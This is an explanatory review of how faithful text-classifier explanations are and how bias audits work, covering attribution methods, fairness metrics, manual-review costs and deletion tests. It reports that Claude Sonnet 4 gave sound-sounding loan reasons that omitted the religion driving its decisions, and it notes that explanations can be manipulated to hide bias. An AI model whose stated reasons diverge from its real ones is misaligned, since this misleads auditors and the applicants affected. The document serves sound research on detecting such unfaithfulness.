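# Testing whether explanations of text classifiers are faithful, and automating bias audits

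## What an explanation claims about a classifier, and what makes it faithful

A text classifier is a computer model that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as toxic or non-toxic for a comment, or interview or rejection for a job application. Online platforms use classifiers to filter what people post. Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, according to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services.

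A classifier can treat texts about one social group more harshly than texts about another. To check for this, developers often attach explanations to its decisions, such as highlighted words or a written reason, for people to read. How well this check works depends on how accurately the explanations describe the way the classifier makes its decisions.

Some classifiers are small language models, such as BERT, that developers train further on labelled examples. Others are large language models that answer a question in a prompt. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied both kinds on hate speech, and asked the large models to answer yes or no to whether a sentence contained toxicity. Both kinds read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produce a probability $f_c(x)$ that text $x$ belongs to class $c$. A threshold turns the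 probability into a decision.

### Three forms of explanation

A hypothetical toxicity classifier gives the comment "My Muslim neighbour is annoying" a 0.80 probability of being toxic. An explanation of this probability can take three forms.

An attribution gives each token a score for its contribution to the prediction. Here "annoying" might score high and "Muslim" close to zero. Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describe the main ways of computing such scores:

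- Gradient methods calculate how strongly the output would react to a tiny change in the numbers that represent each token.
- Occlusion removes or masks one token at a time and records how far the probability moves.
- Attention methods read off the weights with which the model draws on each token while it processes the text.
- LIME drops many different subsets of tokens, fits a simple linear classifier to the results, and uses that classifier's weights as the scores.
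- SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory and gives each token its average contribution over all the orders in which the tokens could join the text.

These methods measure slightly different things, so they can give the same word different scores for the same prediction. They also differ in speed. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, Wang and colleagues needed about 0.24 seconds per comment for gradients and 4.2 seconds for occlusion.

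A rationale picks out some of the tokens, such as "is annoying", as the reason for the prediction, without scoring them. A written explanation gives the reason in sentences, for instance that the comment insults a neighbour. Sun separates systems that predict first and explain afterwards from systems that write out their reasoning before they answer. Written reasoning can influence the answer only if it comes first, and even then it may leave out something that mattered. An explanation written afterwards may still describe the cause correctly.

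### Faithful and plausible

A moderator who sees "annoying" highlighted, and reads that the comment insults a neighbour, will probably find the explanation convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" for how convincing people find an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the way the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then supplies reasons for a classifier's decisions. It is trained to give reasons that sound like a person's, whether or not they match how the classifier made its decisions. They also describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual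 reasoning. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Everyone else can only compare it with their own idea of a good reason, which measures plausibility. Scoring highlights by their overlap with words that human annotators marked has the same problem. If a classifier gets an answer wrong because of a word it should have ignored, a faithful explanation has to highlight that word, which lowers its score because the annotators did not mark it.

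Measuring whether explanations help people with their work doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflect how the model works.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between faithfulness and plausibility scores across language models, with GPT-4o judging plausibility, but warns that the sample is small. Even a solid correlation would mostly help someone choose between models, and would not tell a reviewer whether a particular convincing explanation gives the model's real reason. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training language models on human feedback could make plausibility and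 faithfulness diverge, because it may reward explanations that people like over accurate ones.

Researchers test explanations against the model's behaviour, for example by deleting the highlighted words and seeing whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg found that such tests rely on assumptions that are hard to satisfy in full, such as that a model reasons similarly whenever it makes similar decisions on similar inputs, and that each part of a text contributes to the prediction independently of the rest. Researchers had mostly used the tests to find a counterexample and declare a method unfaithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg thought unproductive. An explanation loses information because it approximates a much larger computation, so every method will misrepresent the model on some inputs and fail a yes-or-no standard.

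They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree instead. A method might be faithful enough for one model and task, such as classifying the sentiment of film reviews, but not for another, such as question answering. Or it might be faithful on one region of inputs and unreliable elsewhere. They left the question of how much faithfulness is enough as a challenge to the field, and Sun still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem in 2026. For a bias audit, the region of inputs matters most, because a method that is faithful on average could still fail on the sentences that name a social group.

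### Two senses of bias, and two ways to measure it

People use "bias" both descriptively and normatively. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses it descriptively, for a systematic shift in decisions caused by the presence or absence of some attribute. In the paper's simulated hiring task, the language model QwQ-32B accepted applicants 4 percentage points more often when their résumés showed stronger Spanish. That shift is a descriptive bias whatever the job, but whether it is unfair, and so also a normative bias, depends on whether the job needs Spanish.

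*Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) argues that calling a system's behaviour "bias" implies a judgement, so researchers should state what harm the behaviour does, to whom, and why it is wrong. The two positions are compatible if an auditor measures the shift first and then defends the judgement separately. The judgement is easy to defend for the invented comment because the neighbour's religion has no bearing on whether the complaint is toxic. It would be harder to defend if the comment contained a slur, which can be legitimate evidence of toxicity. Wang and colleagues left slurs out of their data for this reason.

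Their measure of individual unfairness starts from a counterfactual input, a copy of the text that names a different group. For a text $x$ that names group $g$ out of a set of groups $G$, with predicted class $\hat{y}$:

$$\mathrm{IU}(x) = \left|\, f_{\hat{y}}(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f_{\hat{y}}\big(x^{(g')}\big) \right|$$

Here $x^{(g')}$ is the copy that names group $g'$. Suppose the invented classifier gives the comment 0.58 with "Christian" in place of "Muslim" and 0.62 with "Jewish". The two copies' average score is 0.60, so individual unfairness is |0.80 − 0.60| = 0.20.

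At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier calls all three versions toxic, so its decisions alone don't reveal the difference in scores. At 0.7, it removes only the comment about the Muslim neighbour. This matters in practice because commercial moderation services return scores and let the customer set the threshold, as Hartmann and colleagues describe. The formula can also miss differences that cancel out, because it averages the copies' scores before comparing them with the original's. If "Christian" had scored 0.95 and "Jewish" 0.65, their average would be 0.80 and individual unfairness would be zero, even though the classifier plainly responds to religion.

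Group disparity compares how well the classifier does on texts about each group. For a metric such as accuracy, the false positive rate (harmless texts wrongly called toxic) or the false negative rate (toxic texts missed), Wang and colleagues add up each group's distance from the average over groups:

$$\mathrm{Disp}_{\text{metric}} = \sum_{g \in G} \left| \text{metric}_g - \overline{\text{metric}_G} \right|$$

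If the invented classifier wrongly flagged 12% of harmless comments about Muslims, 9% about Jews and 6% about Christians, the average would be 9% and the disparity would be 3 + 0 + 3 = 6 percentage points. Calculating this disparity requires correct labels for every text, while measuring individual unfairness doesn't require any labels.

The two measures can rank biases in opposite orders. Wang and colleagues' BERT classifier had an accuracy disparity of 18.07 points on religion and 2.05 on race, but its average individual unfairness was higher for race (3.17 points) than for religion (1.27). Reducing one measure can also increase the other. When they trained BERT on extra copies of comments with the groups swapped, individual unfairness on race fell from 3.17 to 0.50, while the disparity in false negatives rose from 10.04 to 18.45.

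Part of the reason is that group disparity compares different texts. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this measure assumes correct labels and equally difficult texts for every group. Swapping the identity term keeps the rest of the sentence fixed, but it only detects the effect of the swapped words. In their 2024 tests, Google's service wrongly flagged many texts about Muslims, but swapping identity terms revealed no large bias against that group. They suspect related words such as "Islam" were responsible. Swapping did reveal substantial bias elsewhere. Sentences containing "gay" scored on average 0.24 higher than the same sentences with the dominant group's term, slightly more than the gap in the invented example.

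### Fair outcomes and a fair process

Both measures evaluate the classifier's outputs. Balkır and colleagues class them as outcome fairness, in contrast to procedural fairness, which concerns how the model reaches its decisions. For a system that sorts résumés, outcome fairness might mean equal acceptance rates for men and women. Procedural fairness would mean that the system relies on skill-related features and ignores names and pronouns. Balkır and colleagues relate this distinction to the one in anti-discrimination law between disparate impact and disparate treatment.

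A model can reach fair-looking outcomes through an unfair process. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of two loan applicants who are identical except for their social group. Both get the loan, but the model counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other. An auditor who counts approvals would miss this difference. The main argument for using explanations in a bias audit is that they are supposed to reveal such differences.

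How a model reaches its decisions also matters when correcting bias. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) compares models optimised for procedural fairness (a fair decision process) with models optimised for distributive fairness (fair outcomes). Optimising the process reduced the bias that the decision-making itself introduced, and also improved outcomes. Optimising outcomes made the model favour the disadvantaged group to offset the preferences in its training data. Two models with similar outcome scores may therefore have reached them in very different ways.

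Measuring the process is harder, though. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) proposes a metric that uses attributions to capture the decision process, but errors in the attributions carry over to any such metric. Popoola and Sheppard go further and argue that explanations computed after the fact, from outside the model, cannot certify that a process is fair. Their argument doesn't rule out using such explanations to detect an unfair process, which is a lower bar. According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), Xiang and Raji make a different complaint, that machine-learning researchers use "procedural fairness" too narrowly. In law, the term covers the rules and institutions around a decision. For a moderation system, these would presumably include who sets the threshold and whether the commenter can appeal.

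### What an audit by explanation depends on

An audit that uses explanations to look for an unfair process can work only if the explanations match the model and the reviewer reads them correctly.

In the invented example, the attribution doesn't match the classifier's behavior. It gave "Muslim" a score close to zero, but swapping the word moved the probability by 0.20 on average. A reviewer who saw only the attribution would pass the classifier. Arcuschin and colleagues found a real case of the same failure in written explanations. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, pairs of loan applications that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected one application because of its debt-to-income ratio and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Each reason looks sound on its own, and neither explanation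 cited religion as a factor. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

An audit can go wrong when people misread an explanation, even one that is faithful by the usual standard. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines classifiers in which a selector picks out words and a predictor makes its decision from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful rationale because the predictor provably used nothing else. The paper gives an invented review of a film about the history of Iran, which the reviewer found interesting but was disappointed to find so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and has learned from human-made highlights that people do not give such reasons. It therefore classifies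 the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor. The reader sees what looks like an innocent mistake about one word and cannot see the prejudice behind it.

They also checked whether the highlights of real two-part classifiers carried hidden information, by training another model to guess the classifier's decision from only the positions of the highlighted words. On a news dataset with four topics, where chance is 25%, it guessed right between 35% and 42% of the time, depending on the classifier. Nothing in the design prevents the predictors from exploiting this pattern, though the result doesn't prove that they did.

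Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a faithful explanation must also match what its readers take it to mean. Readers may assume that highlighted words support the decision, that they were enough to produce it, or that they include everything that influenced it. Jacovi and Goldberg propose having the classifier decide on the full text first, then highlighting words that lead it to the same decision on their own. This guarantees that the highlighted words support the decision, but not that they include everything that influenced it, which is what a bias auditor most wants to assume. If "is annoying" alone were enough for the invented classifier to answer "toxic", that highlight would pass the check, but a reviewer who took the absence of "Muslim" as a sign of fairness would still be wrong.

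## What manual review of explanations costs and what it misses

In a manual review, a reviewer chooses which of a classifier's predictions to look at and generates an explanation for each one, usually a set of highlighted words. The reviewer then judges whether those words are a proper reason for the decision. In a bias audit, the reviewer mostly looks for decisions that rest on a word naming a social group.

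In *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, Nguyen Tung, Cho and colleagues (2025) used a careful version of this procedure to build a test set. They sampled 1,000 predictions by six classifiers, on tasks such as sorting news articles and product reviews, and explained each prediction with LIME. Three trained annotators first guessed the class from the text alone. They then saw the classifier's answer and the words LIME had picked out, and labelled the prediction trustworthy or untrustworthy, with a vote to settle disagreements. The researchers kept only predictions that both the classifier and the annotators had got right. The final set contained 245 predictions, of which the annotators had labelled 19 untrustworthy, often because irrelevant words had much higher scores than relevant ones.

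Researchers have rarely reviewed explanations to look for social bias in text classifiers. Balkır and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, for papers that cited common explanation methods and mentioned fairness or bias. Some of the papers gave bias as a motivation, but only a handful used explanations to investigate it, and all but one of those used only a few examples, as a demonstration. One team explained just two inputs to illustrate the political bias of a hate speech classifier. The search dates from 2022 and missed work published elsewhere, but in 2025 Wang and colleagues still described most research on the question as qualitative or narrow.

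### The cost of reading

Nguyen Tung and colleagues call manual validation "time-consuming, error-prone, and not scalable". They cite a survey for this and report no timings or error rates of their own. Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, say that judging a heat map, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced a classifier's prediction, takes about as much effort as labelling the image by hand. They don't give a time either, so any estimate of how long manual review takes has to start from an assumption.

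Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes per explanation, and two reviewers read each one to catch each other's mistakes. For 10,000 explanations, the reading takes

$$10{,}000 \times 2 \text{ reviewers} \times 2 \text{ minutes} = 40{,}000 \text{ minutes} \approx 667 \text{ hours}$$

or about 17 weeks of full-time work for one person. At 30 seconds each it would still take 167 hours. And 10,000 predictions is not many for a large platform. At its 2021 rate of 500 million requests a day, Perspective API produced that many in under two seconds.

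Computers can generate explanations much faster than people can read them. At the speeds Wang and colleagues measured for Qwen3-4B on one high-end graphics chip, 10,000 explanations would take about 40 minutes with gradients (0.237 seconds each) and about 12 hours with occlusion (4.204 seconds each). For the much smaller BERT, the same two methods would take about 4 minutes and 55 minutes.

Some methods are far slower. Nguyen Tung and colleagues needed 464,720 seconds to explain and label 3,306 hate speech predictions with LIME on a laptop. That is about 140 seconds per prediction, longer than the two minutes assumed for a human reviewer. It took this long mostly because LIME runs the classifier on 5,000 altered copies of each text. The laptop can run unattended overnight, but a manual review needs the explanations too, so automating the review saves only the reading time.

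### Choosing what to read

Nobody is likely to read all 10,000 explanations, so a reviewer will usually take a sample. Suppose the classifier makes a certain kind of unfair decision in 1 prediction out of 200. The probability that a random sample of 100 contains no example of it is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{200}\right)^{100} \approx 0.61$$

So the reviewer has a 61% chance of never seeing the fault. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the reviewer would need to read 598 explanations, which takes about 40 hours on the assumptions above. One strange highlight is easy to dismiss, though, and a 95% chance of seeing at least three examples requires about 1,260 explanations and 84 hours.

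These figures also assume that reviewers recognise the fault every time they see it. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance of finding no faults in a sample of 100 rises from 61% to 78%. Common faults are much easier to find. If 8% of predictions were faulty, about the share annotators labelled untrustworthy in Nguyen Tung and colleagues' final set, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include several.

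A reviewer is much more likely to find the fault by sampling from the kind of comments it affects. Suppose that all the unfair decisions concern comments that mention a religion, and that a tenth of all comments do. The fault then affects 1 in 20 of those comments, and a random sample of 100 of them would have only a 0.6% chance of missing it. But the reviewer must already suspect a bias involving religion. Balkır and colleagues identify this as a barrier to using explanations for fairness. Most explanation methods for text explain one prediction at a time, so users must decide which biases to look for before they can choose which predictions to explain. This makes the methods less useful for finding biases that nobody suspects.

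A reviewer who finds one unfair decision also doesn't know how far the problem extends. If an explanation highlights "Muslim" in a complaint about a neighbour, the classifier might respond to the word in every comment, only in complaints, or only in that sentence. Developers often need to know which inputs a bias affects before they can correct it. Balkır and colleagues suggest a method called Anchors as a partial remedy. It looks for a set of words in a text that reliably predicts the classifier's answer, so the explanation also describes the other texts it applies to.

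### Biases that look like good reasons

Reviewers can mistake a bias for sound judgement even when they are looking at the right predictions. Balkır and colleagues give the example of a hate speech classifier that wrongly flags posts in a particular dialect, mainly because they contain slurs that the speakers have reclaimed. The explanation highlights the slur, and a reviewer who doesn't know it has been reclaimed will see a good reason to call the post hateful and will approve the decision. The explanation may be perfectly faithful, so a better explanation method wouldn't help.

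Marchiori Manerba and Morini, in *Exposing Racial Dialect Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, looked for a similar bias in a real dataset. Earlier researchers had found that its annotators were more likely to label tweets containing African-American English as abusive, even when the content was neutral. Marchiori Manerba and Morini trained BERT on about 59,000 of the tweets, expecting it to pick up the same bias. They then averaged each word's attribution scores over many predictions to see which words mattered most.

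Dialect words did not clearly stand out. The top words for the abusive class were mostly insults and swear words, as a reviewer would hope, but they also included "gay", "lesbian" and "jew", which pointed to a different problem from the one the researchers were looking for. A common insult ranked third among the words for the non-abusive class. The researchers suggested that this could come from the classifier's mistakes or from friendly uses of the word in African-American English. A list of words can't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters a lot for an audit of dialect bias.

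Other biases don't appear in the words at all. Balkır and colleagues mention differential privacy, a training technique that limits what a model can reveal about any individual in its training data. It reduces accuracy more for under-represented groups, and highlighted words would not show this. Balkır and colleagues also worry about the most common check, which is whether the classifier uses words explicitly tied to a group. At best, this check leads to a "colourblind" model that ignores such words. They suspect that ignoring the words has the same weaknesses as deleting group membership from the data, which other researchers have criticised heavily. A developer who wants to hide a bias can also manipulate a model so that its explanations no longer show its reliance on group words.

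### How often reviewers go wrong

The evidence that manual review is error-prone is better than the evidence that it is slow, but much of it comes from studies of image classifiers. In the largest of these, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues deliberately trained flawed classifiers by adding an artefact, such as a small text tag or a striped pattern, to the training images of one class. They counted a classifier as flawed if adding the artefact to other images made it switch to that class more than 85% of the time.

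They then asked 200 people to assess classifiers of dog breeds. About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group that the classifier might rely on spurious signals, and told the other group nothing. Participants saw the classifier's predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation:

- SmoothGrad, a gradient method, highlights the important parts of the image.
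- TCAV measures how much the classifier relies on a concept that the user has specified, such as stripes.
- Influence functions pick out the training images that most affected a prediction.

Participants rated how likely they were to recommend using the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without a warning, people who saw any of the explanations gave the flawed classifier a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from people who saw only predictions. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. People who saw influence functions also gave the sound classifier a median of 3, so these explanations didn't help them tell the two apart. Among the groups that were warned, only the one shown TCAV explanations rejected the flawed classifier, with a median of 2. TCAV works only if someone specifies the right concept, so reviewers must already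 know what to look for.

An auditor who reads explanations for signs of racial or religious bias is more like the group with the warning, because they know what to look for. The group without a warning better represents auditors who must notice biases that nobody has listed. Text may also be easier to review than images, because a highlighted word is clearer than a highlighted patch of fur. Adebayo and colleagues tested only images and left open how well their findings apply to other kinds of data.

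In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that the explanations may contain the evidence even if people can't see it. They replaced the human reviewer with a second classifier that predicted from an explanation whether it came from a flawed or a sound model. For each artefact, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models on images of simple shapes. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each.

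With heat maps, the second classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset and at least 98% on the other, compared with 50% for random guessing. On the second dataset, it did almost as well on images without the artefact from classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heat maps that a person could use, though they did not test this on people.

The reply doesn't contradict the user study, which tested what people notice in explanations rather than what the explanations contain. It suggests that a computer could get more out of explanations than a human reader. But the second classifier had learned from 70 models with the same artefact, all correctly labelled as flawed. Someone auditing a single hate speech classifier for an unknown bias won't have labelled examples like these.

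Reviewers can also see bias where there is little or none. Tong and Kagal trained five image classifiers to tell doctors from nurses, varying the proportions of men and women in the training images. They decided beforehand to count an explanation as a sign of gender bias if it highlighted the face, head, hair or gender-specific headwear, such as a hijab but not a surgical cap. They then examined 200 explanations per classifier by hand.

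The classifier with balanced training data produced 32 explanations that seemed to show bias, and the other four classifiers produced between 36 and 40 each. But the accuracy gap between subgroups ranged from 2.0 percentage points for the balanced classifier to 25.9 for the most biased one. The balanced classifier may have looked at faces some of the time without much harm, so the 32 explanations aren't necessarily unfaithful. But a reviewer who found 32 suspicious explanations in 200 couldn't tell from that number whether the classifier had a serious problem. Adebayo and colleagues found a clearer false alarm, in which attribution methods highlighted an artefact even though the classifier did not rely on it.

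### A small test on hate speech

Wang and colleagues tested human reviewers on 48 comments related to race that BERT or Qwen3-4B had classified correctly. The reviewers judged whether each comment was toxic, then looked at explanations of the model's prediction. They rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for how easy it was to interpret, and rated how strongly the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias or stereotypes. The researchers compared these bias ratings with individual unfairness, which they had measured by swapping the racial group named in the comment.

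Three of the six explanation methods showed whether each word pushed the model towards its prediction or away from it. The other three showed only the strength of each word's effect. Input × gradient is a gradient method that also uses the numbers representing each token, and KernelSHAP is a faster approximation of SHAP.

| Explanation | Shows direction | Correlation of bias ratings with individual unfairness | Average interpretability (1–5) |
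|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, strength only | No | 0.433 | 2.92 |
| Attention | No | 0.402 | 2.26 |
| Occlusion | Yes | 0.342 | 2.78 |
| KernelSHAP | Yes | 0.254 | 2.52 |
| Input × gradient, strength only | No | 0.123 | 3.18 |
| Input × gradient | Yes | −0.078 | 2.44 |

Annotators found explanations from the strength-only version of input × gradient easiest to interpret, but these explanations barely helped them identify unfair predictions. The scores did contain the information, since the same method did well when Wang and colleagues analysed its scores automatically. The attention explanations were the hardest to interpret but had the second-highest correlation. A team that chose the explanation method its reviewers found clearest could easily end up with a poor one.

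Showing less information sometimes helped. The two occlusion methods use the same scores, but one drops the plus and minus signs, and annotators did better with that one. Four of the six annotators said the unsigned explanations were less noisy and so helped them detect bias more effectively.

Even for the best method, which had a correlation of 0.433, the ratings accounted for only about 19% of the variation in individual unfairness. The study is also too small to rank the methods with much confidence. If each comment counts as one independent observation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.17 to 0.64 for the best method and from about −0.17 to 0.39 for the most readable one, so the two overlap considerably. The annotators also didn't rate bias without an explanation, so it's hard to know how much the explanations added to what they could guess from the comment.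 Wang and colleagues took the results as a promising sign for human auditing. The results do suggest that some explanations give reviewers a useful hint, but it would be risky to clear an individual prediction of bias based on its explanation.

### What people notice without a list

The best argument for manual review is that people can notice problems nobody told them to look for. A program that checks whether a classifier relies on words from a fixed list of group names will miss a bias tied to any word that is neither on the list nor closely related to a word on it. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) say in *FIND* that their method of manual review can remove religious and racial bias as well as gender bias, even if the developers didn't know about those problems beforehand. Of these biases, they tested only gender bias, which they had chosen in advance, but their other experiments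 provide some support for the broader claim.

Their method doesn't require anyone to read explanations one at a time. The classifiers were small neural networks that reduced each text to 30 numbers, called features, before choosing a class. For each feature, the researchers made a word cloud of the phrases in the training data that activated it most strongly. Ten crowd workers judged which class, if any, each cloud fitted. If the majority disagreed with how the classifier used a feature, the researchers switched that feature off and retrained the classifier's final step.

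In one experiment, the classifier had to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. Many of its most prominent words for atheism were people's names, such as "Keith" and "Schneider", which happened to appear often in the training data. After the researchers switched off the features that workers had rejected, the classifier's F1 score, an accuracy measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on a different set of religious web pages. It fell slightly on the original data, from 0.853 to 0.828.

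Another classifier judged whether clothing reviews were positive. Its training data had no obvious flaws, but the researchers switched off six features based on the workers' answers. One of these features responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appeared in positive reviews because parents were describing how much their children liked something. Nobody had told the workers to look for children's ages. Removing the six features improved the classifier's average performance on reviews of music, restaurants and other products.

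This seems to conflict with the results of Adebayo and colleagues, whose participants did badly without a warning, but the tasks were quite different. The crowd workers saw patterns collected from the whole training set instead of explanations of individual predictions. They also only had to say which class some words belonged to, not whether the classifier as a whole was good enough to use. Both differences probably made their job easier.

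The results on gender bias were mixed. One classifier, which used biographies to distinguish surgeons from nurses, often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. The researchers told workers not to treat gender words as evidence for either job, then used their answers to switch off an average of about 11 of the 30 features. A measure of the gap between the genders in false positives fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and the equivalent measure for false negatives from 0.338 to 0.149.

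On a dataset of abusive language, the same procedure made gender bias worse. The workers had kept many features that responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which fit the abusive class but also mention a gender. They had made the same mistake with the biographies, keeping features that responded to phrases like "his surgical expertise". The researchers then had one annotator apply a stricter rule and reject every feature whose word cloud prominently included gender words. This reduced bias on both tasks, apart from one measure on a second abuse dataset that stayed about the same, but it lowered the abuse classifier's F1 score on the original dataset by 4%. The stricter rule worked better because it left less to the reviewer's judgement, but it only covers biases that someone has thought to write a rule for.

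Summarising the classifier's features as word clouds also makes manual review more manageable, at least for a small model. With ten workers per word cloud, 30 features require 300 judgements, however many predictions the classifier makes. BERT has 768 features at the equivalent stage, so it would require 7,680 judgements. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also had less promising results with a different kind of network, possibly because its word clouds didn't accurately show what each feature responded to.

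## Testing word-importance explanations by deleting and keeping words

Researchers usually test whether an attribution is faithful by deleting the words it ranks highest, since removing a word that contributed to a prediction should change the prediction. The test has five steps:

1. Run the classifier on a text and record the predicted class and its probability.
2. Compute an attribution and rank the tokens from the highest score to the lowest.
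3. Delete the tokens at the top of the ranking, for example the top 20%. In the companion test, keep those tokens and delete all the others.
4. Run the classifier on what remains and record how far the probability of the original class has fallen.
5. Repeat this for many texts and average the results.

The test doesn't require correct labels or human annotators, and it costs only a few extra runs of the classifier for each text.

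### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined the two measures that most later work uses. For a text $x$ with predicted class $\hat{y}$ and a rationale $r$, they are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_{\hat{y}}(x \setminus r) \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_{\hat{y}}(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the rationale. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because the classifier loses confidence without it. It should also have low sufficiency, because the classifier stays almost as confident when it sees nothing else. Either score can be negative, which means that the classifier became more confident after the change.

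The invented classifier gave "My Muslim neighbour is annoying" a 0.80 probability of being toxic. Suppose it responds to shortened versions as follows:

| Text the classifier reads | Probability of toxic | Drop from 0.80 | What the drop measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| My neighbour is annoying | 0.50 | 0.30 | Comprehensiveness of "Muslim" |
| My Muslim neighbour is | 0.60 | 0.20 | Comprehensiveness of "annoying" |
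| Muslim | 0.55 | 0.25 | Sufficiency of "Muslim" |
| annoying | 0.65 | 0.15 | Sufficiency of "annoying" |

The two measures rank the rationales differently, and both rankings can be right. "Muslim" has the better comprehensiveness because deleting it lowers the classifier's confidence more, while "annoying" has the better sufficiency because the confidence stays closer to 0.80 when it is the only word kept. An auditor who looked only at sufficiency would choose "annoying", the highlight that leaves religion out.

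The scores also depend on how many words the rationale contains. DeYoung and colleagues first set the length to the average length of the rationales that people had marked in each dataset. Most datasets don't come with such rationales, and any single length is somewhat arbitrary, so they also averaged over several. They deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and called the average drop the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

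$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{k \in B} \Big( f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_{\hat{y}}(x \setminus r_k) \Big)$$

Here $B$ is the set of deletion sizes and $r_k$ is the top $k$% of tokens. Suppose a comment has 100 words, and deleting the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 words lowers the probability by 0.10, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.50. The AOPC is the average of these drops, 0.30. The top word is missing from all five shortened texts, so a method raises its score most by ranking the right words first. For sufficiency, the evaluator keeps only the top $k$% and averages in the same way.

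An AOPC of 0.30 is hard to interpret without a baseline, so DeYoung and colleagues also scored ten random rankings of the tokens. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients and 0.129 for attention, compared with 0.058 for random rankings, so all three methods identified important words better than chance. On a dataset of factual claims to check, attention did no better than chance, with comprehensiveness of 0.037 against 0.034 for random rankings and identical sufficiency scores of 0.122. On a dataset of sentence pairs, keeping the words with the most attention hurt the prediction more than keeping random words did (sufficiency of 0.583 against 0.487).

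### Agreement with leave-one-out scores

Another common test uses the whole attribution instead of its top few words. The evaluator removes one token at a time, which is called occlusion, and records each drop in probability as that token's leave-one-out score. The evaluator then correlates these scores with the attribution's scores. In the example, the leave-one-out scores are 0.30 for "Muslim" and 0.20 for "annoying". The attribution gave "annoying" a high score and "Muslim" almost nothing, so the two methods rank the words in opposite order.

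Occlusion is itself an attribution method, so comparing another method with it doesn't settle which of them is wrong. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, agree with earlier critics that neither a high nor a low correlation is much evidence about faithfulness, because nobody has established that the comparison method is faithful.

Leave-one-out is least reliable when words duplicate each other. If a comment contains both "Muslim" and "mosque", and either word is enough to raise the classifier's score, deleting only one changes nothing. Both words get a leave-one-out score of zero, even though the classifier responds to religion. An attribution that correctly gave weight to both would do badly on the test.

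### The problem with damaged texts

The main objection to all these tests is that a text with words missing is unlike the texts the classifier was trained on. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, explain that evaluators usually attribute a drop in probability to the loss of important words, when it may have happened because the remaining text is so unusual.

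The worked example has this problem too. "My neighbour is annoying" is an ordinary sentence, so the 0.30 drop from deleting "Muslim" probably reflects the word itself. "My Muslim neighbour is" is incomplete, so part of the 0.20 drop from deleting "annoying" could come from the broken grammar. The two sufficiency scores are even harder to interpret, because few comments in the training data would have been a single word long.

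Many evaluators replace each deleted word with a mask token, a placeholder that models such as BERT learn to handle during pretraining, instead of closing the gap. This keeps the length of the text the same, which matters because length can be a clue to the class. But *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) points out that these models are usually pretrained on texts with only 12% or 15% of the tokens masked, whereas a deletion test can mask all of them. The models may also lose the ability to handle the mask during fine-tuning.

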